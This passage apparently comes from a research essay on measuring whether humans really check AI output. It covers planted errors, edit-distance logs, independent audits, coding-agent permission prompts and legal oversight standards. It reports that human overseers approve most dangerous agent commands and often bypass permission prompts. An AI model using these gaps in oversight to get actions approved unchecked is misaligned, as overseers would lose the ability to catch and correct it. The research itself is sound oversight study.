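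Some of those editors may have noticed a problem and only partly fixed it. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed", a broader description than "overlooked". All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how often they would have made similar mistakes writing alone. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians might have missed an even larger share of the errors from a more reliable system.

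*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found the same mixture of repairs and remaining errors when beginners edited AI-written audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what a video shows. The errors were the AI's own rather than planted. One draft described a circle as being around the centre of a neuron when it was around the centre of one section, and most editors left such subtle errors in place. Some edits also introduced new problems.

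### Whether the trace predicts who catches the error

Biro's experiment recorded physicians' edits, but other experiments recorded much more. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues has the most detailed record. Software logged participants' time, typing and tests, smart glasses tracked their gaze, and participants rated their own work after each task. They fixed a hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts.

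| Signal | Defect fixed (28 attempts) | Defect missed or not fixed (43 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Gaze fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Confidence in the result, out of 5 | 4.2 to 4.3, depending on the round | 3.9 to 4.1, depending on the round |
| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Produced output that could expose the defect | 26 of 28 | 9 of 43 |

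Time on task looks like a strong predictor of catching the defect, and it remained one after the researchers allowed for the round, task order and repeated attempts by the same person. But it includes time spent on repairs, so catching the defect caused some of the five-minute gap. The published averages don't show how much.

Gaze was an unreliable sign of success. Across all attempts, people who fixed the defect had fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute. But the sixteen participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed another had more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measures were not useful either.

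Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for judging whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts. Self-rated thoroughness was more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants with mixed results rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Participants who always gave high ratings were not more thorough than those who always gave low ones.

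What people tested was the best predictor of whether they fixed the defect. Participants who fixed it were 4.4 times as likely to have produced output that revealed it as those who didn't. Lijo's AI reviewer is a simpler example because each of its lookups was a real check of one line of the accounts. It caught 32% of the planted errors when allowed one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An employer could score checks this way only on drafts whose errors it already knew, because nobody can tell whether a test could expose a defect without knowing what the defect is.

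Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tried a lighter kind of planted error on 55 students in an introductory programming course. Their tool suggested code one line at a time and occasionally offered a deliberately wrong line, such as one that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. The students did not know about these false suggestions, and a student who accepted one failed that check.

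Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also failed more checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (where 1 would mean an identical ordering). Part of this correlation arises because the two rates overlap: accepting a wrong line with Tab counts towards both, and a student who accepted everything would fail every check. Time spent looking at a suggestion before acting, a separate measure, had a correlation of only −0.26 with failure. With 55 students, a correlation of that size is on the border of what chance could produce.

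Review time also depends on things that have little to do with catching errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed code with injected faults while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some segments as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the more complex segments when these had the AI label, yet their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. The researchers did not score who found the faults, so the extra time may or may not have helped.

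A better display can shorten a review without much changing its accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user and asked 12 people to check the agent's answers. Participants found errors faster with the new display (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, but they suggest that a minimum review time set for one version of the software could be wrong for the next.

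### Slower radiologists were easier to mislead

A radiology study shows most clearly why a long review shouldn't be taken as a careful one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. In half of the scans, a commercial AI system had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The researchers selected these errors from the system's real output.

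The three least experienced readers were certain that these harmless spots were clear in 63% of their ratings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings either way. Yet with the AI, the experienced readers spent 118 seconds per scan, while the inexperienced readers spent 164. If a hospital required two minutes per scan, the rule would mainly put pressure on the experienced readers, even though the AI had misled them least.

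Experience sometimes gives less protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

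The radiology experiment closest to ordinary AI drafting is a small one. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, gave three readers draft reports on chest scans and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. The median time from opening a case to signing it fell from 573 seconds with a standard template to 435 with a draft. The signed reports contained slightly fewer significant errors with the drafts, but the difference could easily be chance. (Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a radiology AI company.)

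Acosta and colleagues did not test whether longer reviews caught more of the planted errors, and 59 reports from three people would hardly have been enough to tell. The readers also worked at very different speeds. When working from the template, one took a median of 354 seconds and another 904. Applying a single time limit to both would mostly measure their usual pace.

Comparable experiments on lawyers and auditors are hard to find. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected citation errors, but they used it to test AI checkers. GPT-5, now an old model, found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources, but it also raised many false alarms. Researchers could use the same excerpts to test human reviewers. Such tests are clearly needed, since the team found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated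 citations.

### Plants as a routine check

Employers could also plant errors in everyday work. The argument for this is that most organisations have no other way to measure whether their reviewers catch errors. *From authoring to editing* argues that the safety of AI systems that draft clinical notes depends on physicians catching errors, but that studies of their use measure documentation time and workload.

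Airports have planted threats in this way for years. At a security checkpoint, software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that real threats are so rare that screeners become less likely to report them. The fictional images make threats more common and give screeners regular feedback. The software also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they report. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

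A firm could do much the same with AI drafts. Software would occasionally change a figure or delete a warning, record whether the overseer corrected the error, and tell her about it immediately afterwards. It would also have to record what she did with sound drafts, because someone who rejects every draft catches every planted error. A high catch rate is therefore evidence of genuine judgment only if the overseer also approves sound drafts.

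Feedback of this kind might improve reviewing as well as measure it. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better where to make them. One participant explained that, after a surprise failure, they thought "there might be a trap in the questions, so I checked more thoroughly". Practice may account for some of the gain.

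The effect may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect does fade this quickly, a yearly test would do little to keep reviewers careful for the rest of the year.

### How many plants it takes

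Suppose an overseer reviews 500 drafts a year, 2% of them contain a planted error, and she catches eight of the ten errors. Her catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. She would have less than a 2.5% chance of catching eight or more if her true rate were below 44%, and a similarly small chance of catching eight or fewer if it were above 97%. Adding more planted errors narrows the interval slowly.

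| Plants | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Showing that somebody is very reliable takes even longer. An overseer who misses exactly 5% of errors has a 0.95^n chance of catching n planted errors in a row. That chance first falls below 5% when n is 59, so the firm needs 59 catches without a miss to be 95% confident that her miss rate is below 5%. At ten planted errors a year, this would take nearly six years. If she misses one, the firm needs 93 planted errors in total.

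These numbers make it risky to apply a pass mark to individuals. If the firm retrained everyone who caught fewer than seven out of ten, it would retrain 12% of overseers whose true catch rate was 80% and pass 17% of those whose true rate was only 50%. It also couldn't sensibly rank one person's eight catches above another's five, because if both had a true catch rate of 65%, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. Airports have far more data. At the one that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the system projected each fictional image an average of 376 times in a year.

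Very poor performance shows up sooner, since a few misses in a row are strong evidence of inattention under the likelihood ratios worked out earlier. A firm can also learn a good deal about its whole review process by pooling results across overseers. Twenty overseers with ten planted errors each would provide the 200 in the last row of the table, although the true interval would be somewhat wider because some overseers are better than others.

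The pooled result also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If the same overseers corrected 240 real errors that year and caught 80% of the planted errors, there were probably about 300 real errors in total, and about 60 got through. The interval in the table gives a range of about 40 to 85. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

Missing a planted error doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer can also fail to recognise it. The process trace can help tell the two cases apart. An overseer who approved the faulty draft after eight seconds almost certainly did not read it. One who spent 15 minutes on it with the source accounts open may need training, or the planted error may have been unfair.

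### Plants that differ from real errors

The statistics measure how well an overseer catches planted errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than the ones the AI makes. In the coding experiment, some defects were far easier to catch than others, so a firm that planted only the easier ones would have thought its reviewers were competent.

Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how well his mix of errors matches the mix in real papers. His result is about AI reviewers, but *For the record* makes a similar point about clinicians who check AI-drafted notes, who have to notice what is absent, which may be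 harder than correcting what is there. In Biro's simulation, the reply about the child with ketoacidosis left out the real danger, and 15 of the 20 physicians let it pass. An overseer's record of catching wrong figures would be weak evidence that she can spot a missing warning.

One remedy is to plant errors that the AI made in earlier work and somebody later found. These errors are realistic, but they over-represent the kinds that people can find. A better source would be errors that the first reviewer missed and a complaint or audit later revealed.

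Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by their appearance. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 fictional threat images from an airport, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

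Such images are probably easier to detect than real threats, so the airport's average hit rate of 88% likely overstates how often screeners would catch a real one. The greater danger is that screeners will start looking for signs of the software instead of signs of a bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful, because most of the images look realistic and screeners with higher hit rates also do better on a separate certification test. The hit rates may therefore be a sound way to compare screeners, even if they are too high.

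They suggest placing more threats inside bags, but keeping some in trays so that screeners don't neglect trays. The equivalent for AI drafts would be to have someone inspect each planted error in advance, and to plant errors in every type of draft. A changed total that no longer matches the chart beside it is easy to spot, although real AI errors are sometimes just as inconsistent.

### Plants that escape, and the effect on trust

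Unlike a fictional gun, a planted error in a real message to a patient could hurt someone. Biro's physicians were answering simulated messages, so the errors they missed did no harm. In live work, the software would have to hold every approved draft that contains a planted error and restore the correct text before sending it. Even then, a colleague might copy the wrong figure from the draft while it was waiting, or the overseer might remember it and use it elsewhere. Telling the overseer about the planted error as soon as she decides reduces the second risk. For drafts that people act on immediately, such as instructions in an emergency, it would be safer to put whole simulated cases into the queue or to plant nothing.

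Planted errors may also make people trust the AI less than they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. An overseer who mistakes planted errors for the AI's own could check far more than the real error rate justifies. But a firm can label each planted error as soon as the overseer has dealt with it and publish the AI's real error rate separately. It can also keep planted errors much rarer than the 10% minimum in that experiment.

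Trust in the employer is harder to protect. Hutchison's students did not know that some suggestions were false, and an ethics board approved this deception for a single class. Staff who discovered a secret programme at work might reasonably feel that the firm had set traps for them, and they could start blaming their own oversights on planted errors. The firm could instead tell staff that some errors are planted without saying where, as is done with airport screeners.

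Telling people that errors have been planted will probably make them check more carefully, so the catch rate will no longer show how they behaved before they were told. This is a much bigger drawback for a researcher than for a firm that plans to keep planting errors. Once Tomas knows that some totals are wrong on purpose, he has a reason of his own to compare them with last quarter's.

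## Edit and approval records from working systems

Records of edits and approvals often accumulate without the effort that planting errors takes. A hospital or software company may hold thousands of AI drafts, along with the approved versions and the names of the people who approved them. These people were doing their real jobs, which is a clear advantage over a simulation. But the records don't list what was wrong with each draft.

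### How to measure an edit

The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, counted in characters or whole words. Suppose an AI drafts the patient instruction "Start aspirin, 75 mg per day", and two doctors each change one word.

| Approved version | Character edits | Word edits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start aspirin, 75 mg a day | 3 | 1 of 6 | Cosmetic |
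| Stop aspirin, 75 mg per day | 3 | 1 of 6 | Reverses the instruction |

One doctor's change from "per" to "a" takes one substitution and two deletions, and the other's change from "Start" to "Stop" takes two substitutions and one deletion. A log that stores only the edit distance would show 3 for both doctors.

Edit distance can also exaggerate a change. If a reviewer moves a 50-word paragraph to the top of a report, a simple word-level count records 50 deletions and 50 insertions. Researchers in machine translation often use a variant that counts the whole move as one edit.

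The division between surface edits and meaning edits goes back to *Analyzing Revision*, a 1981 paper by the American writing researchers Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte. A meaning edit adds information to the text or removes it, so a rewording that keeps the meaning is a surface edit. Meaning edits range from those that affect a detail to those that would change a summary of the whole text.

By this test, the first doctor made a surface edit and the second made a meaning edit. The test doesn't show which doctor was right. If the patient needed aspirin, the second doctor put a dangerous error into a sound draft.

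### Correcting machine translation

Translators were correcting machine drafts, a job called post-editing, decades before ChatGPT. Hans Krings, a German translation researcher, asked translators to think aloud while post-editing. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), he distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time the work takes, technical effort is the physical work of inserting, deleting and moving text, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice a fault and decide how to fix it.

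A clock can measure how long a reviewer spent on an AI's output, and an edit log can show what the reviewer changed. An employer looking for genuine judgment mostly cares whether the reviewer evaluated the output, which has to be inferred.

The time, editing and thinking that a correction takes are related, but not closely enough to use one as a measure of another. A translator may puzzle over a mistranslated idiom for a minute and then replace one word, while a string of wrong word endings takes many keystrokes and little thought. Maarit Koponen (2012) found roughly this pattern when she examined sentences where the number of edits did not match people's ratings of the effort. Joss Moorkens and colleagues (2015) compared ratings of how much effort a sentence would need with measures of the time, editing and thinking it actually took. The correlations were moderate and the raters often disagreed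 with each other, but the sample was small.

A moderate correlation may be good enough for estimating a translation department's workload, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one translator thought about one sentence, especially a sentence she left alone. She may have compared it carefully with the original and found nothing to fix, and her technical effort would still be zero.

### What doctors change in AI-drafted notes

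Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared 248 drafts with the final notes that 20 doctors at a Melbourne hospital submitted. The median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted no words from at least half of the drafts.

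The content of the additions is more informative than their length. The team used an automated comparison to check each addition against the consultation transcripts, and 722 of the 872 (83%) matched something in them. So doctors were mostly restoring or expanding something that had come up with the patient. To do that, they had to notice that something was missing, which is fairly good evidence that they were paying attention to those parts of the note.

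The time figures are much weaker evidence. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the scribe saved 7.1 hours of work, but they assumed that doctors read every draft once at 238 words a minute. A doctor who signed a draft unread would have received the same credit for reading it. The word counts are also only approximate: the drafts plus the additions, minus the deletions, come to about 60,500 words, but the submitted notes contained 54,140. (One of the authors is affiliated with the scribe's maker.)

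Other hospitals' records suggest that edits to clinical notes are mostly about content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, into categories that could overlap. 40% of the passages involved a test, procedure or other order, 30% a symptom, 27% a medication and 26% a diagnosis. Only 12% involved terminology and 7% style.

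However, the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results don't cover drafts they signed unchanged. The categories differ from Faigley and Witte's. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" counted as style, although it weakens a claim about what caused the illness. Even trained coders agreed only moderately on how to label the edits (0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

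For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team interviewed 30 clinicians about why they made such edits. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned billing, coding or legal requirements (25), detail specific to their specialty (25), and making notes more professional or easier to review (26). One doctor writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case it turns up later. An oncologist adds details about consent because the hospital needs them for billing. Both edits change the note's meaning, but neither shows that the doctor was checking the draft for mistakes.

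### Why edit rates vary so much

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports edit data for 960 of them. The scribe's maker measured editing by dividing the number of word-level edits by the length of the finished note. The median ratio was 9%, and physicians left 143 notes (15%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

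The physician at 1.9% was not necessarily more careless than the one at 69.3%. In the pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated for safety, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Internal medicine specialists found more problems but changed a median of only 9.5%. The ear, nose and throat specialists' heavy editing probably had more to do with how they like to write than with errors, though only three of them took part and the rated notes may not be the ones with edit data.

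The physicians also judged that 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One wrongly added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have had such an error. The physicians presumably fixed the errors they reported, but Taylor and colleagues did not match the ratings to the edits, so the number of errors that reached patients' records is unknown.

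The way researchers clean logs of editing time creates a different problem. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with their conventional ones across 14 emergency departments. The median difference in active editing time was only ten seconds. The measure left out any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so two minutes of silent reading was not counted. The study also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, which the researchers considered implausible.

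Those choices are reasonable for a study of workload, but if the same data were used to study rubber-stamping, they would exclude some of the most careful reading and some of the most suspicious approvals.

Doctors seem much less willing to use AI drafts when they answer patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes live systems in which staff used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and another in which they used only 2.6% with few or no edits. In Biro's simulation, physicians sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. The live systems were early ones, so use may have changed since.

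A draft that a doctor didn't use is ambiguous too, because she may have read and rejected it or never looked at it. The reply she wrote instead can sometimes show which happened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medication for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

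### How many errors survive review

*For the record* reports the most encouraging result on medical review, a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans reviewed notes drafted by speech recognition.

The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), describes a different process. It examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned the recordings into text, and professional transcriptionists corrected the text before the doctors reviewed and signed it.

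| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors from 468 to 41 before the doctors received the notes, and the doctors reduced it to 21. About half of the significant errors that reached the doctors therefore survived their review, though this is a net figure, since a doctor could also have introduced an error. The percentages give the share of notes that had at least one error, not the share of errors.

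One surviving error was a missing abbreviation. A doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN", meaning "as needed". The signed note left out "PRN", so the prescription read as a scheduled dose.

Transcriptionists in the study also marked words they could not make out with a blank between question marks, for the doctor to fill in, and these marks worked much like planted errors. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained them, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. Noticing a mark takes no medical knowledge, so a doctor who left one in probably had not read that part of the note, although some may have seen the blank and been unable to remember the word.

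Recorded review times would not have identified those doctors. Zhou and colleagues measured the time from when a note was returned to the doctor to when the doctor signed it. The median was more than 23 hours, and the longest was 146 days.

Neither the 7.8% nor the survival rate of one half is a good estimate for current AI scribes. The software in the study transcribed what doctors said, whereas a scribe selects what goes in the note. The doctors also had professional help that most scribe users would not have.

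### Approvals of computer code

Software teams keep unusually detailed approval records. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually opens a pull request, where colleagues can read, comment on and approve the change before someone merges it into the project. A common approval comment is "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that careful reading, a hurried click and an automatic merging rule can all leave the same record.

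Voss also cites *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024), which found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large software projects received approval without a comment. In a manual check, reviews without comments were superficial 3.5 times as often as reviews with comments.

Most silent reviews could still be adequate at that ratio. For example, if 10% of the commented reviews were superficial, 35% of the silent ones would be. Pull requests with silent reviews had more code added after approval, which the reviewer might never have seen. But teams did not reopen the related issues significantly more often, so the study offers no clear evidence that silent review led to worse software.

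Two more recent studies compare pull requests from AI coding agents with those from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers how many receive comments or human review, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers who reviews them.

| Measure | AI agent's code | Human's code | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% | *3100 Opinions* |
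| Merged with no human review (average across projects) | 34.5% | 30.5% | *3100 Opinions* |
| Of those reviewed, only AI agents took part | 57.6% | 52.9% | *These Aren't the Reviews* |
| Of those reviewed, only humans took part | 8.1% | 25.2% | *These Aren't the Reviews* |

People seem to leave less evidence of review on an agent's code than on a person's. The gap is only four percentage points in how often code is merged without human review, but it is much larger in how often humans alone do the reviewing. A caveat in the second study is that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

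Some human comments on pull requests are commands to an AI agent rather than reviews. These made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 1.6% on pull requests written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more fixing.

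It can be unclear who counts as the reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests produced by a person and an AI together received no outside review or comment. That looks alarming if the person was the author, because nobody else checked the work. But if the AI was the author, the person who gave it the task may have reviewed the code before submitting it. *3100 Opinions* likewise notes that a project in its data can seem to have more or less independent review depending on whether the agent or its user counts as the author.

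### Permission prompts

Some coding agents ask for permission before running a command, so they can generate far more approvals than code review does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests reflexively. The 97% approval rate alone can't show that, because attentive users would also approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless and useful. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they were willing to object, but a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a routine command does.

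Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This suggests that repetition made people less careful, although testers with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

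A rough combination of the two results suggests that approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one.

Real users might do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own files or projects. The company also had an interest in the comparison, because it used the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers failed so often that people who did moderately better would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

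An approval log can also omit choices that users made in advance, and one such choice may have authorised thousands of commands that nobody checked individually. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that the share rises with experience.

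### Twenty-six frozen versions

Edit distance is especially misleading when someone directs an AI instead of typing. In *Who wrote this? Measuring the human contribution when writing with AI* (2026), Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, tried to measure his own influence on an essay he wrote by directing Claude. (Schnell's similarly titled paper covers a separate case.) Zach saved a copy each time the work changed hands. He kept 26 versions after the first rough draft, along with his instructions and the full conversation.

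Zach first counted who had typed the surviving words. Claude had typed 72% of them, Zach 26%, and an outside editor 2%. He then looked at who had caused each of the 83 substantive changes between versions. People caused 87% of them, and Zach himself caused 84%. Claude started the other eleven, all of which involved checking facts, finding material or routine maintenance.

One of his instructions shows why the two counts differ so much. The essay described three letter writers as company executives, and Zach objected in the draft, "THESE LETTERS DO NOT SAY CEO." Claude confirmed the problem, rewrote the example and replaced two other people whose letters did not state their credentials. Zach's six-word objection changed several passages, but in an edit log without it, the changes would have appeared to be Claude's.

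This is one self-reported case, and the 87% is less reliable than it looks. Zach and Claude did all the coding themselves. The count starts after the first draft, so it leaves out Claude's choices in that draft, which supplied 24% of the final words. A change prompted by a human can also contain a good deal of the AI's judgment. Zach once asked for a number, for example, and Claude found three candidates and recommended against the one already in the text.

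The record Zach kept is the more useful part of the exercise, because another person could use the same versions and instructions to code the changes again and see whether they reached a similar figure. But the record would show much less about passages he accepted without comment, which he may have checked carefully or skimmed.

### What an independent audit adds

A low edit rate can mean either that the draft was good or that the reviewer didn't read it. Suppose doctors at each of two clinics change an average of 3% of the words in their AI-drafted notes. An independent auditor randomly selects 200 notes from each clinic and compares the draft and the signed version with a recording of the consultation.

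| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of words changed | 3% | 3% |
| Serious errors in the drafts | 4 | 40 |
| Errors corrected before signing | 3 | 10 |
| Errors left in the signed notes | 1 | 30 |

The edit log contains only the first row. The audit shows that Clinic A has a good scribe, while Clinic B has a bad one and doctors who miss most of its mistakes.

The audit is less informative about the doctors at Clinic A. They caught three of four errors, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. At Clinic B, the range is 13% to 41%. Better AI leaves fewer errors to catch, which makes audits of human checking less informative, as it does with edit logs. Clinic A would need a much larger audit, or some planted errors, to find out whether its doctors were reading.

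An audit has to include notes that nobody edited, since a doctor who signs without reading would leave errors there. It should also count errors that doctors introduced, because edits can make a note worse. Someone other than the signer should do the audit, because a person who overlooked an error when signing may easily overlook it again. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked the safety of a scribe by auditing their own notes.

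Independent auditors also miss errors. When two people in Zhou's study separately marked errors in the same notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary words. If their misses were independent, two auditors together would overlook about 5% of errors, so it makes sense to have a second auditor check at least part of the sample.

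Auditors also need something to compare the draft with. For Ruth's sales report, that would be the company's accounts. For a clinical note, it is usually the recording or transcript, but products differ in how they keep these. *For the record* notes that guidance in England recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. A hospital that follows this advice to protect patients' privacy would have to choose its audit sample, with suitable consent, before the recordings are deleted.

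## Legal tests and disputes over whether a human really decided

An audit can show how well a group of doctors checks AI drafts, but courts and regulators often have to determine whether a person really decided one particular case or only clicked a button after software had decided it. They must rely on whatever records survive, sometimes years later. Several laws now require a human decision, but they specify the powers a reviewer must have in much more detail than the evidence needed to show that she used them.

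### What the laws require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

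Most of the Act's oversight requirements concern what an overseer can do rather than what they did. A working "reject" button would help a firm comply even if the overseer never thought of pressing it. The Act also requires automatic logs, but for most systems it doesn't say what a log must contain to prove that oversight took place.

Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. It is therefore worth checking the amended timetable before relying on Article 14.

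Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can avoid those restrictions by showing that a human took part, but EU guidance excludes merely symbolic involvement, as lecture slides on the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022) explain. Under that guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

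The UK rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The 2023 version of the AI guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, predates the Act but is more specific about evidence. It recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may count as automated. Ruth would routinely agree with a good system too, so her firm would need better evidence than her approval rate.

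Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, found that American bills variously call for human "oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" or "intervention". A 2025 Virginia law requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Some bills drop the duty to disclose AI use if a person has reviewed the document, which gives a business a reason to arrange a cursory review.

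Other American proposals are more demanding. California's SB 947, a 2026 bill, would require a human reviewer to compile independent evidence about a worker before an employer acted on an algorithm's recommendation. Another California bill, SB 1011, would give workers on critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations.

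| Standard | Authority to override | Reasons or evidence | Minimum review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | No written reasons for each approval | None |
| EU guidance on the GDPR | Required | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | None |
| UK regulator's guidance, 2023 version | Required | Monitor how often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs | None |
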